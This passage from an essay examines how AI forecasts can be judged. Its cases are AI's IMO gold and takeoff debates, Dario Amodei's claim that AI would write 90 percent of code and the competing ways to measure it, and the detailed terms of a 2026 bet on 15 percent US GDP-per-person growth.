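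How AI won further weakens the link to takeoff. Christiano had planned to consider a hard takeoff more likely after a gold medal because he thought it would show that engineering effort mattered more than the smooth scaling of machine learning. His main worry had been a traditional theorem prover that got lucky with an easy exam. But both winners were language models, and OpenAI said that its model used general methods with very little work specific to the Olympiad. This arguably looks like scaling. However, OpenAI's researchers also credited new techniques that few people had believed in, which sounds more like Yudkowsky's account.

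The result still depended partly on luck in the choice of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that AI solved were rated between 5 and 25, no harder than problems it had solved before, while problem 6, which AI did not solve, was rated 50. Only one other IMO exam since 2000 had so many problems rated 25 or below. Epoch AI saw no clear sign of a new ability, but it did see real progress in reliability, because the models got five proofs right with one submission each.

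The best AI systems' scores seem to have risen gradually, from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026, which is one more problem each year. Expectations moved much less evenly. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the median forecast for the first AI gold went from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later. Someone could cite the scores in support of Christiano and the forecasters' surprise in support of Yudkowsky. But three scores on exams of different difficulty can't settle much, especially as the 2024 system had extra time.

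Gwern Branwen had raised a more general version of this problem in the 2021 comments. Language models had become steadily better at predicting text, but no one could tell in advance from that smooth curve what GPT-3 would be able to do. Yudkowsky agreed, and expected that people could find smooth curves underlying even a sudden catastrophe. The forecaster Matthew Barnett replied that researchers do study how prediction scores relate to particular skills, and that he would be surprised to find many abrupt jumps. People betting about gradual progress therefore have to specify which measure should change gradually.

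Christiano had proposed such a measure in the same comments, for the value of machine translation. He guessed that most of its growth, counted in doublings, would come in years when the value less than tripled. If the value grows 100-fold in five years by multiplying by about 2.5 each year, all of the growth counts as gradual. If it instead multiplies by 1.2 in four of the years and by 48 in the other, about 84 percent of the doublings come in that one year. The measure tests directly for a jump, and either man could win a bet on it long before the end of the world. Yudkowsky thought that translation might spread suddenly without earning much, and asked about the number of users instead. Christiano expected the same pattern for users, but thought "users" would be hard to define. They never turned the idea into a bet.

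## "AI will write 90 percent of the code": a number without a measure

Christiano worried that the "users" of machine translation would be hard to define, and "code" is no easier to define. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, forecast that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Although he gave a number and a deadline, people could still fairly disagree a year later about whether the forecast had come true, because he had not specified what the 90 percent was a share of.

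### The remark in context

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei was answering a question about jobs. The host had asked whether AI would let everybody do more or leave them on the sofa living on a basic income.

Amodei said he was concerned, and used programming as his example because AI was progressing so fast there. He thought we were three to six months from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what a program is for, settle its overall design, make it work with other people's code and judge whether it is secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive while it was still bad at these tasks, and eventually to take them over too.

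The deadline for 90 percent therefore fell between 10 June and 10 September 2025. The forecast about essentially all code is much weaker, because "may" is compatible with any result.

Some reporters made both forecasts stronger. Fortune (2025) wrote that AI would be writing "90% of all the code produced", and a caption under Amodei's photograph changed his "may" to "will".

### What he left open

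Anybody grading the forecast has to settle four questions that Amodei did not answer:

- Whose code? He could have meant Anthropic's, the software industry's or the whole world's, including the code of students and hobbyists.
- What is the unit? A grader could count lines, or the changes that programmers merge (add to the shared code behind a product), or the hours of work that the code would have taken a person.
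- When has AI "written" something? It may have typed the final version, drafted something that a person then edited, or suggested the end of a line that a person accepted with one key.
- Does throwaway code count? Programmers often write a short script to test an idea, run it once and delete it.

Suppose a programmer called Mei works with an AI agent for a week. The agent writes 15,000 lines of scripts, which she runs once and deletes. It also drafts 3,000 lines for her company's product, and she rewrites 1,000 of these before merging. She types another 2,000 lines herself. The agent's lines go into the product in 5 large changes and hers in 15 small ones.

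| Measure | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| All lines, including scripts | 18,000 / 20,000 | 90% |
| Merged lines that the agent drafted | 3,000 / 5,000 | 60% |
| Merged lines that the agent drafted and Mei left alone | 2,000 / 5,000 | 40% |
| Merged changes that the agent drafted | 5 / 20 | 25% |

Mei's employer could say that AI wrote 90 percent of her code that week, a critic could say 25 percent, and both would be right.

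### The verdicts of autumn 2025

In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He added that people thought his forecast had failed because the company had not fired 90 percent of its engineers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes this in its post *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and points out that 70 percent is very different from 90.

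The technology news site The Information asked Claude about the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code, but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. The low grade depends on reading "the code" as everyone's code. Rahul Sonwalkar, the founder of an AI startup, judged the forecast less harshly. He would not have been surprised if AI wrote, or produced the first draft of, 90 percent of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users interact with.

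In October Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, according to Mint's *90% of code at Anthropic now written by AI*. Benioff asked whether he meant all the code at Anthropic. Amodei answered that it was true of many teams but not uniformly, a qualification that Mint's headline left out.

Redwood Research gave the most useful verdict because it separated the measures. From public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, it estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of the lines merged across the company and about 90 percent on a minority of teams. Counting every script that was at all useful would probably bring the company's figure closer to 90 percent than to 50. Redwood Research thought most people would take the claim to mean merged lines. By that measure, the forecast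 was probably false even for Anthropic, and it looked substantially worse for the whole software industry.

Redwood Research also estimated how much credit Amodei should lose. It took his remark to imply about a 65 percent chance of success within six months, and guessed that a sceptic would have gained a little over one bit from the result. On a simple yes-or-no question, one bit would mean the sceptic had given failure a 70 percent chance, twice the 35 percent attributed to Amodei. Amodei never stated a probability, so the 65 percent is also a guess.

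Amodei also told Benioff that engineers could focus on the remaining 10 percent and become ten times more productive. This follows only if writing code is the whole job and every line takes equally long, and his own list in March shows the job includes more than that. Suppose Mei used to spend 40 percent of her time writing code, and AI now does 90 percent of that work. Even if directing the AI takes no time, she saves 36 percent of her time, so she can do 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6, times as much work. Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose code was 90 percent AI-written would be less than twice as productive.

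### Choosing the measure afterwards

In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, Jessica Taylor called the claim "False in the relevant sense" and added that the number of lines, for example, is not a relevant metric.

In a comment thread headed *Dario Amodei*, a reader objected that Amodei probably meant lines of code, which are a natural measure of how much code there is, even if they are a bad measure of productivity. Taylor replied that a worldwide count of lines would not be interesting because a short script can generate any number of them. She preferred to count code merged at particular big technology companies, and expected that AI had written less than 90 percent of it.

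Her objection to counting lines is sound, but it shows only that the forecast was less important than it sounded. If Amodei meant lines and AI wrote 90 percent of them, he was still right. Taylor's alternative also requires a grader to decide how to count the merged code.

Amodei also specified his measure only after making the forecast. In a February 2026 interview, published by Patel as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he had forecast that AI would write 90 percent of the "lines of code", a phrase missing from his original remark, and that this had happened "at least at some places". He called his forecast "a very weak criterion" and listed increasingly strong ones: AI writing all the code, doing 90 percent of a software engineer's tasks, doing all of today's tasks, and reducing the demand for engineers by 90 percent. He complained that people had taken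 him to mean the last of these when he meant only lines of code.

As with Dreyfus on chess, a later clarification deserves credit only as far as the original words support it. The transcript supports Amodei's complaint about jobs, because he immediately said that programmers would still have work to do. It is also reasonable to read 90 percent of the code as 90 percent of the lines. But the qualifier "at some places" makes the forecast nearly impossible to prove false. According to Mint, the head of Y Combinator, which invests in startups, had said earlier in 2025 that a quarter of its current companies used AI to write at least 95 percent of their code.

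It is less clear whether the forecast was about Anthropic. Amodei introduced it with "what we are finding", which suggests his own company's experience, but he was describing a world in which AI writes the code. Redwood Research called it charitable to read the forecast as being only about Anthropic. The reader who had argued with Taylor doubted that this reading was charitable, because AI's share might be highest at companies that do routine work with a lot of repetitive code. But Anthropic has extra reasons to use its own product.

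Neither critics nor defenders of the forecast should choose the measure after seeing the figures. A critic could pick merged code across the industry, and a defender could pick all code on the teams keenest on AI. Judged by what the audience would have understood in March, the forecast was false for the industry in September 2025 and probably false for Anthropic's merged code. It may have been true of all code at Anthropic, including scripts. Amodei has some reason to complain about critics who turned his remark into a forecast of mass layoffs. He has less reason to complain about those who counted code differently, since he could have specified a measure himself.

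### Anthropic's figures in 2026

Anthropic later confirmed that the percentage depends on whether throwaway code counts. *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines merged into the company's code. A footnote explains that Anthropic's leaders had estimated 90 percent or more because they included scripts and experimental code. The company considers the lower figure conservative, partly because other software generated some of the remaining lines.

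Anthropic announced a higher figure in October, when it filed its *Form S-1* (2026) to sell shares to the public. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote over 90 percent of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. That was a year after the later of Amodei's two deadlines. The filing came nineteen months after his remark and left two of the original questions open. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not define a "contribution", which could be a line, a change or a group of changes. Anthropic also did not disclose how much of Claude's code went into use without human edits.

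A different measure from the same company gives a much lower number. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development and collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the research, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Anthropic also reported that its engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Its figure for the previous quarter was 8 times for a typical engineer, and it had warned that even this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. One reason, according to METR (2026), is that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. Another is that people may ask it for code they would never have bothered to write, worth perhaps 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code.

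Extra code of this kind raises AI's share without replacing anybody's work. If people write as many lines as ever and AI writes ten times as many in addition, AI's share is 10/11, or 91 percent. Daring Fireball's blog post *Claim Chowder* (March 2026) guessed that AI was by then writing 90 percent or more of all new lines, but called Amodei's remark "too facile" for this reason.

### Figures for everyone else

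Nobody has counted the world's code, so that guess can't be checked, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes even the industry's share as unmeasured. Companies publish their own figures, but Thubron warns in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* that they are not always comparable. Google's 75 percent is the share of new code that AI generated, while the 84 percent announced by the financial company Chime is the share of shipped code that AI helped with.

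Wider counts also use different units. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports figures from GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, on pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* samples GitHub's public pull requests for marks that agents leave, and AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) looks for agents among the co-authors of changes to critical open-source software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used work records from 718 firms, and UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* gives the agents' share. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, asked over 15,000 professional developers about their own work for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), and ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？*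 reports their answers.

| Whose code | Measure | AI's share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on GitHub | Pull requests that an agent started | Over 40% | September 2026 |
| Public code on GitHub | Sampled pull requests with an agent's mark | 32.5% | September 2026 |
| One million open-source projects | Pull requests with an agent as co-author | 10% | May 2026 |
| 718 firms | Proposed changes that came from agents | 10.8% | March 2026 |
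| Professional developers | Their estimate of code that agents wrote entirely | 47% | May to July 2026 |

Some of the spread comes from timing, since GitHub's figure was only 17 percent in March. Pull requests are also a poor guide to lines of code, because a pull request can change one word or add a thousand lines. Still, none of these measures was near 90 percent a year after the deadline.

The developers' answers show that AI's share of the code depends heavily on what "written" means. On average, they attributed 47 percent of their code to agents alone, 38 percent to themselves with AI's help and 27 percent to themselves without it. These figures add up to 112 percent because JetBrains calculated the averages from the midpoints of ranges. When they are rescaled to total 100 percent, AI's share is 42 percent if only the agents' own code counts, and 76 percent if code that people wrote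 with AI's help counts too.

### Three forecasts Amodei could have made

Amodei could have limited his prediction to Anthropic and said, "In August 2025 Claude will write at least 90 percent of the lines we merge, counting only lines that no person edited first, and we will publish the count in September." This would probably have been false, given Redwood Research's estimate of about 50 percent. The count would have shown how fast a company with strong reasons to use its own product could hand over its coding to AI, but very little about other companies.

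A forecast about programmers in general could have used an existing measurement. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) describes a classifier that distinguishes AI-written Python functions from human-written ones. The classifier put AI's share in the United States at just over 30 percent at the end of 2024. Amodei could have predicted that, by September 2025, the same classifier would find that AI wrote 90 percent of new Python functions by American developers on GitHub. The share would have had to nearly triple in nine months, and the later figures suggest that the prediction would have failed by a wide margin. The result would have shown how quickly AI was spreading among ordinary programmers, though only for Python code on GitHub.

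The host had asked about jobs. Amodei could have answered, "In September 2025, programmers at 50 firms will use AI on a random half of their tasks, and will finish those in half the time." Nobody ran such a trial, but Chen and Stratton's later results give reason to doubt that he would have been right. After firms introduced agents, they produced 30 percent more code, but their rate of completing tasks did not change significantly. Changes took 49 percent longer to get from submission to merging, and reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often. If AI had written 90 percent of the lines and the programmers had still not finished in half the time, the trial would have shown that they spent most of their time on work other than typing code.

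## A bet on explosive economic growth: closing loopholes one clause at a time

Amodei also thinks AI could push economic growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year, according to *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026). Others in the industry mention 30 percent or more. People call this "explosive growth", a phrase that specifies no country, size or deadline. In August 2026 five people replaced it with a number that a US government agency publishes every quarter, and spent much of their effort ruling out cases where that number would mislead.

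### What each side means by explosive growth

Researchers usually set a high bar for explosive growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines it as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the total output of all countries. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a similar threshold and gives about even odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of this century. For comparison, American output per person grew by about 2 percent a year in the twentieth century.

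Most economists expect far less. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu thinks AI might add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years (Harford, 2025, *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*). Charles Jones says AI is probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, but he expects it to have only a modest effect on growth for a decade or two (Conversable Economist, 2026).

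*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap largely to AGI, which AI researchers expect and most economists do not. That explanation doesn't fit Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics. He and his colleague Alex Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. But they argue that double-digit growth also requires AI to automate the whole economy quickly, people to keep spending heavily on whatever it automates, firms to invest and find buyers, cyberattacks not to destroy much of the gain, and AI to speed up research. They consider growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Growth of 4.7 percent a year would still double output in 15 years.

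Models can support the opposite view. In one built by Epoch AI, growth may exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks, though growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of them. Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary textbook model can also produce explosive growth, so they disagree with the optimists about whether the assumptions hold in practice.

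Moll and Imas may have read one of the claims they criticise as stronger than it was. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas treat as growth of 100 percent a year. In the words they quote, Douglas does not say how long each doubling would take. Two doublings in ten years would need growth of just under 15 percent a year, and 15 percent is the figure in Moll's bet.

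### The terms

In a post on X on 14 August 2026, Moll proposed a bet. The philosopher William MacAskill replied with terms the same day, and they and three others settled the details in public over the next two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll, 2026) sets out the final terms. MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, defined as the highest figure for any quarter up to one year earlier. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win. GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces, and "real" means adjusted for inflation.

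The agreement consists of three separate bets. MacAskill stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Albanie and Cohen each stake $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. If Ho failed to pay, Moll would not have to cover Ho's debts.

### One series, measured over a year

The bettors named a single data series, the official quarterly figure for real GDP per person from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), so nobody can later search other statistics for one that supports his side, as people did with AI's share of code. The series is adjusted for inflation and measured per person, so a year of 15 percent inflation with no extra output would not count, nor would growth that came only from a larger population.

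Comparing quarters a year apart also prevents a brief rebound from deciding the bet. American news reports usually give quarterly growth as an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow if it kept up that pace for a year. That rate was over 30 percent in the third quarter of 2020, as businesses reopened during the Covid-19 pandemic. A bet on "growth at a rate of 15 percent" would have paid out, although output was still below its level before the pandemic.

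The bet's test also differs from comparing the average for one calendar year with the average for the next. Suppose output per person is 100 in every quarter of one year, then 104, 108, 112 and 116 in the next. The last quarter qualifies, at 16 percent above the peak, but the average for the year is 110, which is 10 percent higher. Someone who read only the summary, "at least 15% within a single year", might expect that year not to qualify.

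### Growth from the previous peak

Moll's side needed protection against a recovery from a deep recession. If output per person falls from 100 to 85 and then returns to 100 within a year, it has grown by 15 / 85, or 17.6 percent, but is no higher than before the slump. In spring 2021 American output was about 12 percent higher than a year earlier for this reason, so a deeper slump could have produced a figure above 15 percent. Measuring growth from the previous peak prevents such a recovery from falsely resolving the bet.

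| Case | A year earlier | Previous peak | Now | Growth over the year | Growth above the peak | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from a slump | 85 | 100 | 100 | 17.6% | 0% | No |
| AI boom straight after a slump | 85 | 100 | 112 | 31.8% | 12% | No |
| AI boom without a slump | 100 | 100 | 116 | 16% | 16% | Yes |
| Second year of 14 percent growth | 114 | 114 | 130 | 14% | 14% | No |

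The clause makes it harder for the fast-growth side to win. After a fall to 85, output would have to rise 35 percent within a year, to 115, to qualify. In the table's second case, the economy grows by almost a third in a year and AI causes much of that growth, but MacAskill still doesn't win. He would need another year of very fast growth from the new peak. The clause therefore does more for Moll's side than remove false positives, but only if a boom follows a severe recession.

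### Counting only humans

The next clause, which the record links to a post by MacAskill, protects the fast-growth side. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide output by the number of humans. Suppose output rises by 20 percent and the human population stays the same, but statisticians also count AI systems equal to a tenth of that population. Output per "person" would then rise by only 9 percent (1.20 / 1.10 ≈ 1.09), and without the clause MacAskill would lose even though output per human had risen by 20 percent.

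The BEA is unlikely to count software as people by 2033. But the clause covering that case is only one sentence long, and the bettors would find it much harder to agree on once one of them stood to lose money by it.

### Close calls, revisions and a missing judge

The BEA publishes a first estimate of GDP about a month after a quarter ends and normally revises it twice over the next two months. The bet pays out as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, unless the result is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, in which case the bettors wait for the third estimate. If the first estimate is 15.2 percent and the third is 14.7, the fast-growth side does not win on the first figure.

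Outside that band, the first estimate settles the bet at once, which puts speed ahead of accuracy. A first estimate of 15.6 percent counts even if the BEA later lowers it to 14.8. The band assumes early errors of around half a point, which might be too optimistic for an economy changing faster than any that statisticians have measured.

The BEA also revises its figures for years as it receives better data. Under the terms, revisions do not reopen a settled bet, but they could still affect one that hasn't settled, with odd results. Suppose the third estimate for some quarter is 13 percent and the BEA raises it two years later, before the bet settles. A revised figure of 15.6 would win the bet, but 15.2 would lose it, because 15.2 falls within the band and the bettors would then have to use the third estimate of 13.

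If the BEA abandons the series or the bettors dispute the result, a neutral arbiter decides, but the bettors have not chosen one. They will have to agree on a name when each side already knows which arbiter would suit it. The growth bet has no equivalent of the Long Now Foundation, which could break such a tie for Kurzweil and Kapor.

### What the odds reveal

The fast-growth side stakes one dollar for every four the other side stakes. If *p* is the probability of a qualifying quarter, the fast-growth side breaks even when 4*p* = 1 − *p*, or *p* = 20 percent. Someone who cares only about average winnings in dollars should bet on fast growth if they put the probability above 20 percent, and against it if they put it lower.

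Accepting these odds shows at most which side of 20 percent a person is on. If MacAskill thinks the probability is 30 percent, he expects to gain 0.3 × 40,000 − 0.7 × 10,000 = $5,000, but he would also accept if he thought it was 21 or 90 percent. In Asterisk's 2023 debate *The Great Inflection?*, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu put the probability of explosive growth at 65 percent, and the economist Matt Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent. They could have taken opposite sides of a bet at odds implying 40 percent, even though neither held that estimate.

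Even the break-even probability of 20 percent is inexact, because a dollar may be worth less to the winner after a boom. The bettors adjust the stakes for consumer prices, which preserves what the money can buy, but a richer person needs it less. If MacAskill values a dollar half as much in a world of explosive growth, his break-even probability rises to 33 percent. If he also thinks there is a one-in-four chance that he won't receive the money, it rises to 40 percent. Similarly, if losing $40,000 would hurt Moll only half as much after a boom, he could sensibly bet against explosive growth while giving it a 30 percent chance.

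A single year of growth just above 15 percent would not halve the value of money to most people, so this correction is large only if the boom is much bigger than the bet requires. In MacAskill's case, the correction also depends on what charities could do with the money, because Moll would send MacAskill's winnings to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. After a boom, such charities might have plenty of donors, or they might need the money more than ever.

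Nobody has deposited the stakes, so the parties are relying on each other's honour. A deposit would make payment safer but tie up money for more than seven years, which also distorts odds. *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?* (Parry, 2026) describes a prediction market where the implied chance of Christ's return before 2027 was 1 to 4 percent for most of 2026. The odds can stay this high even if few traders believe them, because someone who bets against the return at 97 cents has to wait until the end of the year to collect a dollar, and could earn about 4 percent a year on a government bond instead.

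Another solution is to pay in advance. Caplan (2026) describes such a bet in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He gave Greg Colburn, who fears that AI will end the world, $250 to spend now, and Colburn must repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. If Moll had paid MacAskill first, MacAskill would not have had to worry about collecting, but Moll would have had to collect from him in 2034.

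People also bet for reasons other than profit, and $10,000 may be a small amount to pay to show that they are sincere. In a discussion of *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, a commenter pressed somebody who expected enormous growth in AI research to bet on GDP growth above 10 percent, because bets "force you to get specific about what you actually believe". The commenter took a cautious answer to mean either a dislike of risk or a lack of belief, but we can't tell which from the size of a bet.

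The economist Alex Tabarrok, known for calling a bet "a tax on bullshit", wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he thought the disagreement was genuine and would side with Moll. The bet has apparently grown since. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) relays the economist Arnold Kling's account that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has joined MacAskill, Robin Hanson has joined Moll, and Moll now stands to lose $80,000 or win $20,000. The odds would still be 4:1.

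A 20 percent probability is high compared with earlier forecasts. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, according to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). The median superforecaster said 5 percent at first and 2.5 percent after months of argument. MacAskill's side needs a probability nearly as high as the experts', but within about seven years and for one rich country instead of the world. AI has also advanced a great deal since 2022.

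### What the number misses

Moll could win the bet and still be wrong about growth. If US output per person grew by 10 percent a year from 2027 to 2033, it would almost double (1.1<sup>7</sup> = 1.95), but no quarter would meet the bet's threshold. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely. Most of Amodei's range of 10 to 15 percent also falls below the threshold, so a second bet at 8 or 10 percent would better separate Moll's baseline from Amodei's forecast. Conversely, one year of 15 percent growth would satisfy the bet but fall well short of Christiano's doubling in four years.

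GDP is also a proxy, and it may poorly measure some of AI's effects on people's lives. If a free chatbot correctly answers a question that a patient would have paid a doctor $150 to answer, GDP falls by $150 unless the patient and the doctor find other uses for their money and time. Moll and Imas acknowledge that GDP may not fully capture AI's benefits, so they do not treat low growth as proof that AI has achieved little.

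Real GDP weights each product by its share of spending. If an industry that accounts for 5 percent of spending doubles its output in a year and nothing else changes, real GDP rises by at most about 5 percent. Once AI has made a product very cheap, people may spend so little on it that further improvements barely raise real GDP. Moll and Imas therefore ask whether people will keep spending on what AI automates.

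Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, goes further. He accepts that people are usually better off in countries and periods with higher GDP, and he thinks the common complaint about free goods could be fixed in principle. But he argues that GDP is a poor way to compare different paths that technology might take. He writes that, given two possible versions of 2046, we should often hope for the one where GDP grew more slowly. GDP measures prosperity well when everybody has the same tastes and divides spending between goods in the same proportions whether rich or poor. These conditions don't hold, and new technology can make that matter much more. If Trammell is right, the bet may measure GDP growth correctly and still be a weak guide to how much AI has improved people's lives.

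The terms also don't require AI to cause the growth. In 1942 American output per person rose by more than 15 percent because the government was mobilising for war, and a similar mobilisation before 2034 would win the bet for MacAskill's side. A clause requiring AI to be the cause would have closed this loophole, but a judge would have had to decide how much of the growth was due to AI, which economists might dispute for years. Leaving it out was probably sensible, since very few other things could make a rich country grow that fast.

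AI can also raise GDP before anyone benefits from using it, because a data centre counts as output when a company builds it, even if it later stands idle. EconoTimes cites an estimate that spending on AI equipment and buildings contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth in the year to September 2026. Such investment would have to be many times larger to produce 15 percent growth in a year by itself, but it could contribute part of that growth.

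An earlier bet tried to reduce the dependence on GDP by adding energy consumption as a second measure. According to the terms reprinted in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett bet Ted Sanders that in some year by 2043, either world output or world energy consumption would exceed 130 percent of its previous yearly peak. If AI built factories and robots on a vast scale and statisticians failed to value what they made, the growth might still show up in energy consumption, but a cure for cancer that needed little electricity would not.
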